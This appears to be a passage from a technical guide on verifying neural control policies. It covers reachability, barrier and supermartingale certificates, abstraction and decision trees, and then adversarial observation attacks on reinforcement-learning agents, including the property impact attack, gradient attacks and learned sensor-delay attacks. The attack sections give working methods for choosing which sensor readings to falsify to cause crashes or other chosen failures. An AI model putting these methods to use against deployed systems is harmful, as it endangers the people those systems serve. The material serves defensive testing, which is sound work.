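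PREMAP's advantage is that its zero error is proven. It uses linear bounds to find shapes in which every input leads to Y. RF-ProVe instead trains random decision trees on sampled inputs and extracts boxes that seem to lie entirely in the region. It then draws n new samples from each box, unless the box already contains that many, and keeps the box only if all of them lead to Y. To be confident at level 1 − δ that at least a share R of the box leads to Y, it needs:

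n = ln δ / ln R

With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, this comes to 1,379 samples. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so the guarantee for all 136 boxes together, as returned on Dubin's rejoin, is weaker.

None of these approximate results on VCAS proves that the remaining inputs are safe. If Y is the forbidden set, 90.8% coverage means that 9.2% of the unsafe region lies outside the returned shapes. Proving the rest safe requires an over-approximation of the unsafe region, which *PREMAP* (2024) can also compute. Another option is to enumerate the safe inputs as boxes and prove each box safe. Corsi and colleagues do this to decide where a shield, which overrides unsafe actions, can stay switched off.

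A violation rate gives every input the same weight, so it also isn't a probability of failure. The robot's 11% would be its chance of going forward only if all pairs of readings were equally likely. If large errors are rare, the chance is much lower.

### What a passed check can't rule out

A robot can still crash even if its policy passes every check of this kind, because turning does not always prevent a collision, as the ACAS Xu study showed. A better solver would not help, because X, Y and the network do not describe how the robot moves. Reachability analysis over many steps adds the equations of motion.

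In one ACAS Xu collision found by Bak and Tran, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause. A small box of inputs around one end doesn't include the other, so a robustness check could pass at both ends and miss the fault because it never compares the two decisions.

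Recurrent networks are harder to check because each decision also depends on the hidden state. A verifier can copy the network once for each of a fixed number of steps and check the copies as one large network, but this covers only histories of that length. It can instead check all hidden states within chosen bounds, but many of these states may never occur in a real run, and those can cause false alarms.

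Transformers, the networks behind current language models, stay nonlinear even when the on and off cases are fixed, because they multiply computed values together and use the softmax function, which is curved. Some bound-propagation tools, including α,β-CROWN, can handle them. But the image-recognition transformers in one of the competition's 2026 benchmarks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while even the small language models tested on the frozen lake have a billion or more.

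## How to prove safety over many steps in continuous environments

A closed-loop proof in a continuous environment has to cover whole sets of states at once. If a car's position is a real number, even one metre of road contains infinitely many positions, so a model checker such as Storm, which needs a finite list of states, can't prove that the car stays in its lane. A single-decision check can't prove it either, because it doesn't model how the environment changes. Researchers cover sets of states by tracking a set of states forward step by step, finding a function whose values rule out a failure, sorting the states into finitely many groups, or using a decision tree as the policy. All of these proofs need a model of the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action.

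### Reachability analysis

Forward reachability analysis starts with the set of all possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system can occupy one step later. It then repeats the calculation on the new set:

```
reach(initial set, policy, dynamics, unsafe set, horizon):
    X = initial set
    repeat horizon times:
        U = bounds on policy(x) for all x in X
        X = a set containing dynamics(x, u) for every x in X
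            and every action u that U allows at x
        if X overlaps the unsafe set: return "unknown"
    return "no run fails within the horizon"
```

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact sets is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics and a neural network. Each set is therefore an over-approximation, so an overlap with the unsafe set may be a false alarm.

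The over-approximation can grow quickly. Suppose x is a car's distance from the middle of its lane in metres, positive on the left and negative on the right. The policy moves the car sideways by u = −0.5x, so the next position is x + u = 0.5x. A network with two ReLUs computes this exactly:

u = 0.5 · max(0, −x) − 0.5 · max(0, x)

The car starts within 1 m of the middle of the lane and would leave the lane at 2 m. Its distance from the middle halves at every step, so it never leaves the lane.

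An analyst who treats the network and the car separately can't prove this. For x between −1 and 1, interval propagation correctly gives u between −0.5 and 0.5. But adding the ranges of x and u gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5, because the sum includes cases the policy never produces, such as a car on the far left steering further left.

Linear bounds keep the connection between u and x. On this range, max(0, x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) lies between −x/2 and (1 − x)/2. Substituting these gives:

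−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25

The next position is then between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so the car is at most 0.75 m from the middle. The table shows how the largest possible distance changes.

| Steps | True distance | Network and car together | Network and car separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.75 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 0.56 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 0.24 m | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 0.001 m | 0.06 m | 57.7 m |

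The separate analysis fails at the second step. The joint analysis proves that the car stays in its lane for ten steps. It also proves this for any number of steps, because the set of states it computes after one step lies inside the initial set, so every later state must lie there too.

Everett measured the same effect on a system with two features, position and velocity, and a network with two layers of five neurons. The error was the excess area of the computed box, relative to the smallest box around sampled states. A separate analysis had an error of 654,556. A joint analysis with linear programming reduced it to 1,590, and splitting the initial set into 16 parts reduced it further to 34, in about a quarter of a second. A more precise method reached 12 with the same split but took 11 minutes. Every method's bounds became looser over time.

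The shape of the sets also makes them grow. A square that turns by 45 degrees at each step keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the analysis draws a new box after every step, this wrapping effect makes the box 16 times too wide after one full turn. Zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can have slanted sides, avoid the effect for linear motion because they can turn with the set.

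*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the newest comparison, ran six tools on twelve tasks from a 2025 competition. Four of the tasks have requirements that appear to be false, so the tools could only compute the reachable sets. Of the other eight, the paper's own tool, CLIPPER, proved six, and an established tool, CORA, proved five. The two largest systems with a proof have six features each. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds for one, a cruise-control task over 50 steps, and 3.5 seconds for the other, an attitude-control task over 30 steps. No tool solved a quadrotor task with twelve features or a spacecraft docking task with four, so the number of features isn't the only obstacle.

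CLIPPER normally encloses the reachable states in a box at each step. If a check fails, it recomputes the reachable set using linear formulas that go back to the initial state, which preserves more of the dependence between steps. It was still slower than CORA on three tasks in which the system turns. On a unicycle task, for example, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, the error that builds up when boxes enclose rotated sets, which CORA reduces by using zonotopes.

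They also analysed every task in fixed time steps, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m in a tenth of a second, enough to pass through a thin obstacle between two checks. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers the time between steps for policies that hold each action constant until the next decision. It bounds the network's action, then uses polynomials and an error margin to enclose the motion during the whole interval.

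Reachability analysis can also run backwards from the unsafe set, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. This finds the states from which a failure is possible, whereas forward analysis covers only the chosen initial states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, one such backward method, accounts for the worst possible disturbance at every moment, but Manganaris and colleagues note that its traditional form needs a grid over all features, which leads to state explosion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis for neural controllers and reports that this improves performance.

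The same calculation can include sensor errors. If the car's observed position can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the next position is within 0.05 m of 0.5x, and the largest distance shrinks towards 0.1 m instead of 0. Because the calculation allows any error up to that size at every step, it also covers every observation attack with ε = 0.1.

### Barrier certificates

The proof that the car stays in its lane forever didn't depend on the number of steps, only on a set of states that the car can't leave. A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

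1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x under the policy.

The run starts with B ≤ 0 by the first condition, and B stays at or below 0 after every step by the third. Since B is positive in every unsafe state by the second condition, the run never reaches one. For the car, B(x) = |x| − 1 works, because B is positive outside the lane and a distance of at most 1 m is still at most 1 m after halving.

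The third condition concerns only one step, so a long horizon adds nothing to the cost of checking it. The hard part is finding B. A common approach is to train a second neural network as the certificate:

1. Train B on sampled states, with a penalty for each violated condition.
2. Use a verifier to search all states for a violation.
3. Add any violations to the training data and repeat until the verifier proves that none exist.

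The verifier is essential because, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, a trained function may not be a valid certificate. Training may not have enforced the conditions between the sampled states, or no network of the chosen size may be able to meet them. Marzari and colleagues say such methods shift the verification burden without removing it. Training can use recorded runs, but proving the third condition for every state requires the system's dynamics, so the advantage Manganaris and colleagues claim, that these methods don't need an explicit model of the system, applies only to training. If the search for a certificate fails, the policy may still be safe.

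### Certificates when the dynamics are random

If a gust of wind has some chance of pushing the car out of its lane at every step, no barrier certificate exists. One can still bound the probability of failure with a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. To show that a policy stays safe with probability at least p, we need a function V with these properties:

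1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
4. Wherever V(x) < 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x).

To see why this works, follow a run for n steps, but stop it early if V reaches 1/(1 − p). Let q be the probability of stopping early. V starts at 1 or less and doesn't increase in expectation, so its expected value at the end is at most 1. But V is at least 1/(1 − p) in the runs that stopped early, and it isn't negative in the others. Its expected value is therefore at least q/(1 − p). Hence:

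q/(1 − p) ≤ 1, and so q ≤ 1 − p

A run that reaches an unsafe state always stops early, so the probability of reaching one within n steps is at most 1 − p. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit.

The earlier example of the robot and the pit shows how the bound works. Let V = 9ᵏ, where k is the number of cells to the left of the start, which is 2 in the pit. A move to the right, which has probability 0.9, divides V by 9, and a move to the left multiplies it by 9, so the expected next value of V is 0.9 · V/9 + 0.1 · 9V = V. V is 1 at the start and 81 in the pit, which proves that the robot falls in with probability at most 1/81, or 0.0123. The exact probability is 1/91, or 0.0110, so this V cannot prove a limit of 0.012, although the policy meets it. But the same formula gives a bound for a pit at any distance, and we don't need to list the cells in between.

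Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended the idea to policies that must also reach a goal. Until the run reaches the goal, V must fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount e > 0 per step. V starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so in expectation it takes at most 1/e steps for the run to reach the goal or for V to reach 1/(1 − p). The second outcome has probability at most 1 − p, so the policy safely reaches the goal with probability at least p. They tested the method on three control tasks with random disturbances.

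A verifier can't evaluate V at every point of a continuous space. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) divides the space into cells and tests whether V's expected decrease at the centre of each cell exceeds a margin large enough to cover the rest of the cell. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change per unit of distance, so the cells have to be tiny if V is steep.

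High safety levels make V steep. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least a million on the unsafe states. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants, they proved requirements with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

These proofs assume that the dynamics and the policy have no sudden jumps and that the state and the noise stay within fixed limits. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the modeller has to truncate it. The training loop adjusts the policy as well as the certificate, so the final proof may apply to a different policy from the one the analyst started with. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how to learn similar certificates for systems in which noise acts continuously rather than in steps.

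### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction sorts infinitely many states into finitely many groups. The analyst chooses conditions, called predicates, and puts two states in the same group if they satisfy the same ones. An arrow connects one group to another if, under the policy, the system can go from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second in one step. If no path of arrows leads from a group containing an initial state to a group containing an unsafe one, the policy is safe for all time.

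Suppose a robot starts 3 to 4 m from a wall. Its policy moves it 1 m forward if it is at least 2 m from the wall and keeps it still if it is between 1 and 2 m away. Because of a fault in training, the policy also moves it forward if it is less than 1 m away.

The first attempt uses only the condition "distance above 0". This group has an arrow to a crash, because a robot at 0.5 m would hit the wall. But this counterexample is spurious, since a robot that starts at 3 m or more is still at least 2 m away after one step. Only robots closer than 1 m can crash in the next step, so the analysis refines the groups by adding the condition "distance at least 1 m". A robot in this new group stays in it, because it drives forward from 2 m or more, which leaves at least 1 m, and stands still between 1 m and 2 m. This proves that the robot never hits the wall, even though its policy makes a dangerous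 choice below 1 m.

Vinzent and colleagues adapted this method to neural policies and automated the refinement in 2023. For each arrow, a solver reasons about only one decision of the network, not a whole run. A counterexample can be spurious because its steps don't join up, as in the example, or because it requires an action the network wouldn't choose, and the refinement has to rule out both kinds.

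*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes Trainify, a 2022 tool that trains and verifies a network on finitely many groups of states. When Trainify finds a violation, it splits the groups where the violation occurs and trains a new network from scratch. Its proof therefore covers the network it produced, not one a developer had already trained.

The number of groups can double with each added condition, so 20 conditions allow more than a million groups. Manganaris and colleagues describe an early method, based on discrete groups, that verified a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor with lidar but required linear dynamics and a ReLU network. They say such methods have attracted less attention than more scalable ones because the number of groups grows so quickly.

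### Probabilistic abstraction

Grouping also works when the analyst needs a probability. Bacci and Parker developed this approach for policies with continuous states, first for controllers with random faults in 2020 and then for stochastic policies in 2022. The later version turns the groups into an interval MDP:

1. Divide the states into regions.
2. Bound the probability of each action over each region, using methods for single decisions.
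3. Bound where each action can lead.
4. Compute the lowest and highest probability of failure with a probabilistic model checker.
5. Split regions where the bounds are too far apart, and repeat.

For example, suppose a car spends three steps in a region where the policy brakes with probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and failing to brake at any step causes a crash. The probability of a crash is then between 1 − 0.98³ = 0.059 and 1 − 0.90³ = 0.271. If splitting the region shows that the car stays in a part where the policy brakes with probability at least 0.94, the upper bound falls to 0.169.

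### Decision-tree policies

A decision tree picks an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of states that all get the same action. The verifier can therefore split a set of states exactly along the tree's boundaries and apply one known action to each piece, without having to bound a neural network's outputs.

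VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. The tree learns to imitate the network's actions, with more weight on states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. They tested it on CartPole, a four-feature task in which a cart must balance a pole, and proved that a tree is correct for the first ten steps. Newer methods such as SYMPOL train a tree directly by reinforcement learning, so there is no original network to imitate.

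König and colleagues used a new verifier to test whether high-scoring policies are safe. They chose six CartPole policies, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, with average scores of at least 490 out of 500. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but none for 200, and it could prove one safe for only 27. With one of the VIPER trees, 12 of 100 million random starting positions led to a failure, so a test with 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding one.

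Retraining SYMPOL trees on the failures that the verifier found raised the average proven horizon on CartPole from 64 steps to at least 93. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. In a simpler task with two features, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. For this task, 53 of 60 retraining runs produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every starting position. Earlier proofs covered 15 to 30% of the starting positions.

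The over-approximation still accumulates with trees. In CartPole, each step typically made a box at most 0.02% too wide. But if a box extends slightly over a boundary of the tree, it produces an extra piece that gets a different action and may move far from any real run. König and colleagues assume known dynamics without randomness.

A proof about a tree extracted from a network doesn't by itself apply to the network, because the two may agree in nearly all states but differ in one that affects safety. The simplest option is to deploy the tree. Alternatively, an analyst can check that the network chooses the same action as the tree throughout every set of states in the proof. This takes one single-decision check per piece. If all the checks pass, the network's runs are the same as the tree's, so the proof also applies to the network. The network may not fail where the tree does, so the analyst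 should replay any failing run of the tree on the network.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Largest or newest result | Horizon | Guarantee | Assumption about the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Six features, 50 steps, 0.5 seconds (2026) | Fixed, unless a set falls inside an earlier one | No run fails | Known, with bounded disturbances |
| Certificates | Probability of 99.9999% (2024) | Unlimited | No run fails, or a limit on the probability | Known, without sudden jumps, and with bounded noise |
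| Abstraction | Simulated quadrotor in two dimensions (2019) | Unlimited for predicate abstraction | No run fails, or two bounds on the probability | Simple enough for a solver, often linear |
| Decision trees | Two features for 200 steps, four for about 93 (2026) | Fixed in the newest results | No run of the tree fails | Known, without randomness |

The results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For a deterministic system with up to about six features, reachability analysis is a sensible first choice because it needs no second network and can work with an existing policy. If the reachable sets keep growing, a certificate avoids this accumulation over time, but someone has to find one. A random system needs a supermartingale or a probabilistic abstraction. If the developer can still choose the type of policy, a decision tree is easier to verify. Even so,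 the memory limits in CartPole show that four features can be too many for a long horizon.

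## How to find an attack that changes one chosen behaviour

A closed-loop proof can cover every sensor error up to a given size, but a failed proof doesn't show which error causes a particular failure. An attacker or tester can find such an error by choosing a property, changing what the policy observes and recomputing the property's value. For a small model, this calculation is exact and uses the same construction as it would without an attack.

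### Why lowering the reward is a blunt instrument

Most attacks on trained policies try to minimise the total reward, which gives the attacker little control over what goes wrong. For example, in the version of the taxi task that Gross and colleagues published in 2023, the taxi has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. It loses 1,500 points if it runs out of fuel away from the petrol station. With a passenger aboard, it loses 21 points plus the distance to the destination at each step. At an average distance of four cells, it also loses 60 × 25 = 1,500 points over 60 steps of aimless driving. A stranded taxi can therefore get the same total as one that drives around with a passenger who never arrives.

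An operator would soon notice a stranded taxi, but a taxi that keeps refuelling and driving may appear to be working. The two failures probably also need different repairs.

Targeting a property means trying to change the probability of one specified behaviour, such as "the taxi keeps driving with its passenger aboard and never finishes the job". Many papers use "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks that make the network choose a particular action at one step. Forcing one action is often not enough to produce such behaviour, because the policy may recover at the next step and still deliver the passenger.

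### From gradient attacks to reward-impact maps

The basic technique comes from image recognition. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues described the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses a network's gradient to find a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Huang and colleagues applied a modified version to deep reinforcement learning policies in 2017. According to Gross and colleagues, this was the first such attack.

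An attack can greatly reduce a policy's reward. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gradient-sign changes to reduce a policy's score in the Atari game Breakout from an average of 356 points to 34.

Lin and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker doesn't have to interfere at every step. Their timed attack changes the observation only when the policy strongly prefers one action over the others, since a wrong action is likely to do more harm then. They also described an attack that lures the agent towards a chosen state by predicting future states and planning the actions that lead there. This attack targets an outcome, but only one that amounts to reaching a state, whereas "never finishes the job" describes a whole run.

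Chan and colleagues (2020) studied which features to change rather than when to change them. For each feature, their method runs the policy many times, changing only that feature at every step, and measures the average drop in reward. These averages form a static reward-impact map. The attacker then attacks the deployed system by changing the feature with the largest drop. In an image, a feature can be a single pixel, so the attack can change just one pixel throughout the run.

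### The property impact attack

Gross and colleagues also rank features, but by the change in a property value instead of the drop in reward. They call the result a property impact attack. The attacker wants to raise or lower the probability of a chosen behaviour. They know the network's weights and the environment's MDP, and can change the observation in every state the policy visits.

For a chosen feature fᵢ, the attack replaces the observation s with:

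δ(s) = s + ε · sign(∂J(θ, s, a)/∂fᵢ), applied to feature fᵢ only

Here θ is the network's weights, and a is the action that the policy chooses without an attack. J is a loss, a number that is small when the network strongly prefers a. The derivative shows whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the loss. The attack changes only this feature, moving it by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which weakens the network's preference for a.

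The robot and the pit can illustrate the calculation. The robot starts in cell 2, with the pit in cell 0 and the dock in cell 3, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Suppose its network gives "right" a score of 2.5 − x and "left" a score of x − 2.5, where x is the observed position. Increasing x makes "right" less attractive, so the attack adds ε to the position. With ε = 1:

- In cell 2, the robot observes 3 and chooses left.
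- In cell 1, the robot observes 2 and still chooses right.

The probabilities h₁ and h₂ of reaching the pit from cells 1 and 2 now satisfy:

h₁ = 0.1 + 0.9 · h₂

h₂ = 0.9 · h₁

Substitution gives h₂ = 0.09 + 0.81 · h₂, so h₂ = 9/19, or about 0.474. Without the attack, the probability is 1/91, or about 0.011. The property impact is the absolute difference, 0.463. If the robot also observed its battery level but the policy ignored it, attacking that feature would have an impact of 0, so the attacker would attack the position instead.

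In general, the calculation needs only the `build` and `solve` steps from the unattacked case:

```
rank(MDP, policy, property, ε):
    r = solve(build(MDP, policy, property), property)
    for each feature f:
        attacked(s) = policy(s with f changed by the formula above)
        r_adv       = solve(build(MDP, attacked, property), property)
        impact[f]   = |r - r_adv|
    return the features, largest impact first
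```

This works because the attack always makes the same change in the same state, so the policy and the attack together form another memoryless policy and induce an ordinary Markov chain. The taxi has ten features, so ranking them for one property and one value of ε takes eleven chains.

The direction of each change doesn't depend on the property. The formula pushes the policy away from its usual action whether the attacker wants a collision or an empty tank. The property matters only when the method compares the attacks, one per feature, and keeps the one that affects the property most. The method never tries the opposite direction or a change smaller than ε.

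The absolute value also doesn't show whether an attack makes a failure more or less likely. This doesn't matter for the taxi, because its failures all have probability 0 without an attack, so no attack can make them less likely. But if a policy already collides with probability 0.5, the feature with the largest impact may be one whose change prevents collisions. An attacker, or a tester looking for danger, should then rank features by the signed difference r_adv − r.

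### What the attack did to Freeway and the taxi

Gross and colleagues first compared their ranking with a reward-impact map on a simplified version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They estimated the reward map from 300 runs per pixel and calculated the property map with the model checker, using ε = 1 for both. In both maps, the pixels with the most impact lie on the chicken's path.

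The two maps agree, as expected, because they measure nearly the same quantity. The chicken earns one point for crossing and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of crossing, apart from any discount for later rewards. The agreement is still a useful check of the software. The main difference between the maps is that estimates from 300 runs can be off by up to about 0.08 per pixel (with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality), while the model checker's values have no sampling error.

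The taxi experiments test what a reward map can't express. The property for the passenger who never arrives is:

P=? [ fuel>=4 U (G (jobs=1 & !empty & pass)) ]

The taxi keeps at least four units of fuel until it reaches a point from which three things remain true forever: it has completed exactly one of its two jobs, it isn't out of fuel, and a passenger is on board. The formula for this property is in LTL, although the paper calls it PCTL.

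Changing the feature "done" by 1 raises the probability of this behaviour from 0 to 0.19. The attack never produces the version in which the taxi finishes one job and then drives around without a passenger.

The table compares the property impact attack with a plain gradient attack, which may change every feature of the observation by up to ε. Each value is the change in probability.

| Behaviour | Feature changed by the property impact attack | ε | Property impact attack | Plain attack on all features |
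|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | done | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Taxi drives forever without a passenger | done | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | fuel | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel without a passenger | y position | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel before finishing a job (two versions) | x position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collision within 100 steps | x position of an obstacle | 1 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
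| Blackout of a power grid within 100 steps | non-renewable production | 1 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy in a simplified stock market | selling price | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

The two rows about running out of fuel with and without a passenger show why a stronger disturbance can be worse at causing a particular failure. With ε = 2, the plain attack makes the taxi run out of fuel without a passenger with probability 1. Running out ends the run, so the taxi never runs out with a passenger aboard. For that to happen, the taxi must first find the passenger and pick them up, so the attack must leave those decisions intact. Changing only the observed fuel level makes the taxi run out with a passenger aboard in a quarter of all runs.

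The plain attack was better at causing collisions and blackouts, probably because almost any sequence of bad decisions leads to these failures. It also has more freedom under the same ε, since it can change every feature at once. An attacker who wants the strongest attack should therefore include the plain attack in the ranking, which requires one more chain.

The paper lists an unattacked blackout probability of 0.2 for the power grid, but the attack's reported increase of 0.98 would put it above 1. The paper's other figures for the same task imply 0.02. The unattacked collision probability of 0.1 has a similar problem and should probably be 0.01.

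The other detail concerns the taxi that runs out of fuel before finishing a job. Gross and colleagues describe one version of this attack as making the taxi drive to the petrol station first and run out of fuel afterwards. Writing "station" for the petrol station's cell, the printed formula is:

((jobs=0 U station) U (jobs=0 & !station)) U (empty & jobs=0)

An "until" formula is true if its right-hand side is true at the start. Away from the station, jobs=0 & !station already holds, so the part before the last U is true whether or not the taxi has ever refuelled. The whole formula therefore also holds for a taxi that runs out of fuel without visiting the station. The impact of 1 shows that the taxi runs out of fuel before its first delivery, but not that it went to the station first. The formula F (station & F (empty & jobs=0)) would require the taxi to visit the station before it runs out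 of fuel with no deliveries made.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The attacker needs an exact model of the environment to calculate the impacts. An outsider will rarely have one, and a mistake in the model can make the wrong feature rank first. Knowing the network's weights matters less, because Gross and colleagues point out that the same calculation works with any method of changing the observation. An attacker could also train a substitute network and use its gradients.

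In He and colleagues' Breakout experiments, attacks were less effective when they used a substitute instead of the real policy. Gradient-sign changes lowered the score to 34 when calculated on the real policy, but only to 118 when calculated on the substitute. The difference was much smaller for an attack that interfered only at selected moments, with a score of 58 using the real policy and 68 using the substitute. These scores measure reward. They don't show how well a property impact attack would transfer, because such an attack may depend on keeping some decisions correct.

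*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes the attacker knows even less. The attacker has only recordings of the task being done safely, possibly by a different policy, and uses them to train a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints. But the attacker must still read and replace the observation at every step before the policy receives it, and someone with that much access to a robot's sensors may have simpler ways to cause harm.

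The environments are also small. In the code repository for the attack, Gross and co-authors list chains that, without an attack, have 130 states for a stock-market policy, 1,152 for a power-grid policy and 15,133 for a small collision grid. An attack can lead the policy into new states. The method needs one chain per feature, so a camera image with 10,000 pixels would need 10,000 chains, and each one might be too large to build.

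A small change is hard to define for integer features. The smallest possible change is 1, which is a tenth of the taxi's fuel range but the entire range of a yes-or-no feature. Using one ε for all features therefore allows larger changes to some than to others, relative to their ranges. The formula can also produce impossible observations. If "done" takes only the values 0 and 1, as its name suggests, adding or subtracting 1 can give 2 or −1. A simple filter could reject such values, so a realistic test should exclude them.

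A deployed system may have stronger filters too. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that recent defences can mitigate bounded observation attacks even when ε is large. These defences use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise. If a system has such a defence, the tester should include it when building the attacked chain, because the defence and the policy together determine the action.

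The property impact attack changes the observation at every step, which may make it easy to detect. To model an attacker who can interfere at most ten times, the tester can extend the state with a counter of how many changes remain. This can make the model up to eleven times as large. The tester must then either set a fixed rule for when the changes happen or let the model checker choose the timing.

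### What a defender gains from the ranking

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for a defender. A developer who has verified a policy with a model checker already has the weights and the MDP, and can rank the features with little extra work. The property impact attack is therefore more practical for testing a policy before deployment than for attacking a deployed one.

The ranking shows which sensors most need protection against a particular failure. A developer worried that the taxi's passengers will never arrive should look at how the system sets "done". If the concern is that the taxi will run out of fuel before its first job, the observed x position matters more. The developer could then add a second sensor, compare the reading with earlier ones or retrain the policy. The ranking changes with the property and with ε, so each important property needs its own ranking.

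The same calculation can test ordinary faults, such as a gauge that always reads one unit too high. The developer replaces the gradient formula with the fault and rebuilds the chain. If the model is right, the resulting probability applies directly to a system with that fault, without assuming an attacker.

A low impact doesn't show that a feature is safe, because another change within the same bound may do more damage. For "done", the exact worst case is 0.44, more than twice the 0.19 that the gradient attack achieves. Ranking features one at a time can also miss those that do damage only when changed together. Suppose a robot brakes if either of two distance sensors reads less than 2 m. When an obstacle is 1 m away, falsifying one sensor's reading has no effect because the other sensor still makes the robot brake. Each sensor therefore has an impact of 0, but falsifying both readings causes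 a crash.

### Ranking features by simulation

In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a US research organisation, rank features without a model checker. They build directly on the property impact attack but estimate the impacts from simulated runs. Their properties are measurements at the end of a run, such as who won, rather than temporal-logic formulas.

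Bissey and colleagues tested the method on CyberStrike, a game they built. The policy controls four hackers who must work out which nodes of a network defend which others, then disable the defenders before reaching the target. The researchers collected 10,000 observations from the trained policies. They changed one feature of an observation at a time and continued the run only if the policy chose a different action. They then compared the number of defending nodes left at the end with the number in the unattacked run.

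Eight of the ten features with the most impact described which nodes defend which others. The most damaging change was to the feature that records whether node 3 defends node 2. If the policy's input doesn't show this defence, the policy may attack node 2 too early and lose a hacker.

The effect also depended on timing. Changing this feature in the first two steps helped the policy on average, while changing it at steps 10 and 15 hurt the most. A ranking that applies the same change throughout the run can't show this. Bissey and colleagues recorded the direction of each effect, so they could distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones.

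Simulation avoids storing every state but adds sampling error. The feature with the highest estimated impact may rank first partly by chance, so a tester should estimate its impact again with new runs. Bissey and colleagues also changed only one observation per run, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of changes. Their test would miss a failure that needs two well-timed errors.

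### Attacks that learn when to interfere

An attacker can also find the attack with reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 when the chosen event occurs and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted total reward is the probability of the event. Training then searches for an attack on that property without an explicit MDP, though it still needs a simulator or access to the system. For a more complex LTL property, the automaton that tracks the formula could supply the reward.

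*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) uses a collision reward of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attack delays one sensor by ten steps, so the policy might combine the current speed with an old camera image. A learned attacker chooses which sensor to delay and when, up to 30 times in a run of at most 50 steps. The attacker observes the policy's actions but not its weights.

The table shows how often three driving policies collided. The comparison attack also learns its timing but changes the content of observations with gradients.

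| Driving policy | No attack | Random delays of one sensor | Learned gradient attack | Learned delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

PPO and SAC are standard training algorithms, and DARRL is a method meant to make policies robust to false observations. For PPO, learning when to interfere and which sensor to delay made a large difference. Random delays of one sensor didn't increase collisions, and random delays of both sensors raised the collision rate only to 12.0%. For SAC, the gap between the two learned attacks is too small to mean much with 50 runs for each of five random seeds. DARRL was more vulnerable to the gradient attack, so no single attack is the strongest test for every policy.

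Delays also fall outside the usual attack bound. An unaltered camera image from ten steps ago may differ greatly from the current one in many pixels. A policy that tolerates any small change to each pixel could still fail when an image arrives late. To include delays in a model checker's analysis, the modeller would have to add recent observations to the state.

The attack by He and colleagues also uses history: a transformer generates each change from earlier observations, actions and changes, so that successive changes work together. It reduced the Breakout score to about 7 using the real policy's weights and 28 using a substitute. But it aims to lower the total reward rather than cause a particular failure. The same study compares it with a method also abbreviated PIA, which is different from the property impact attack.

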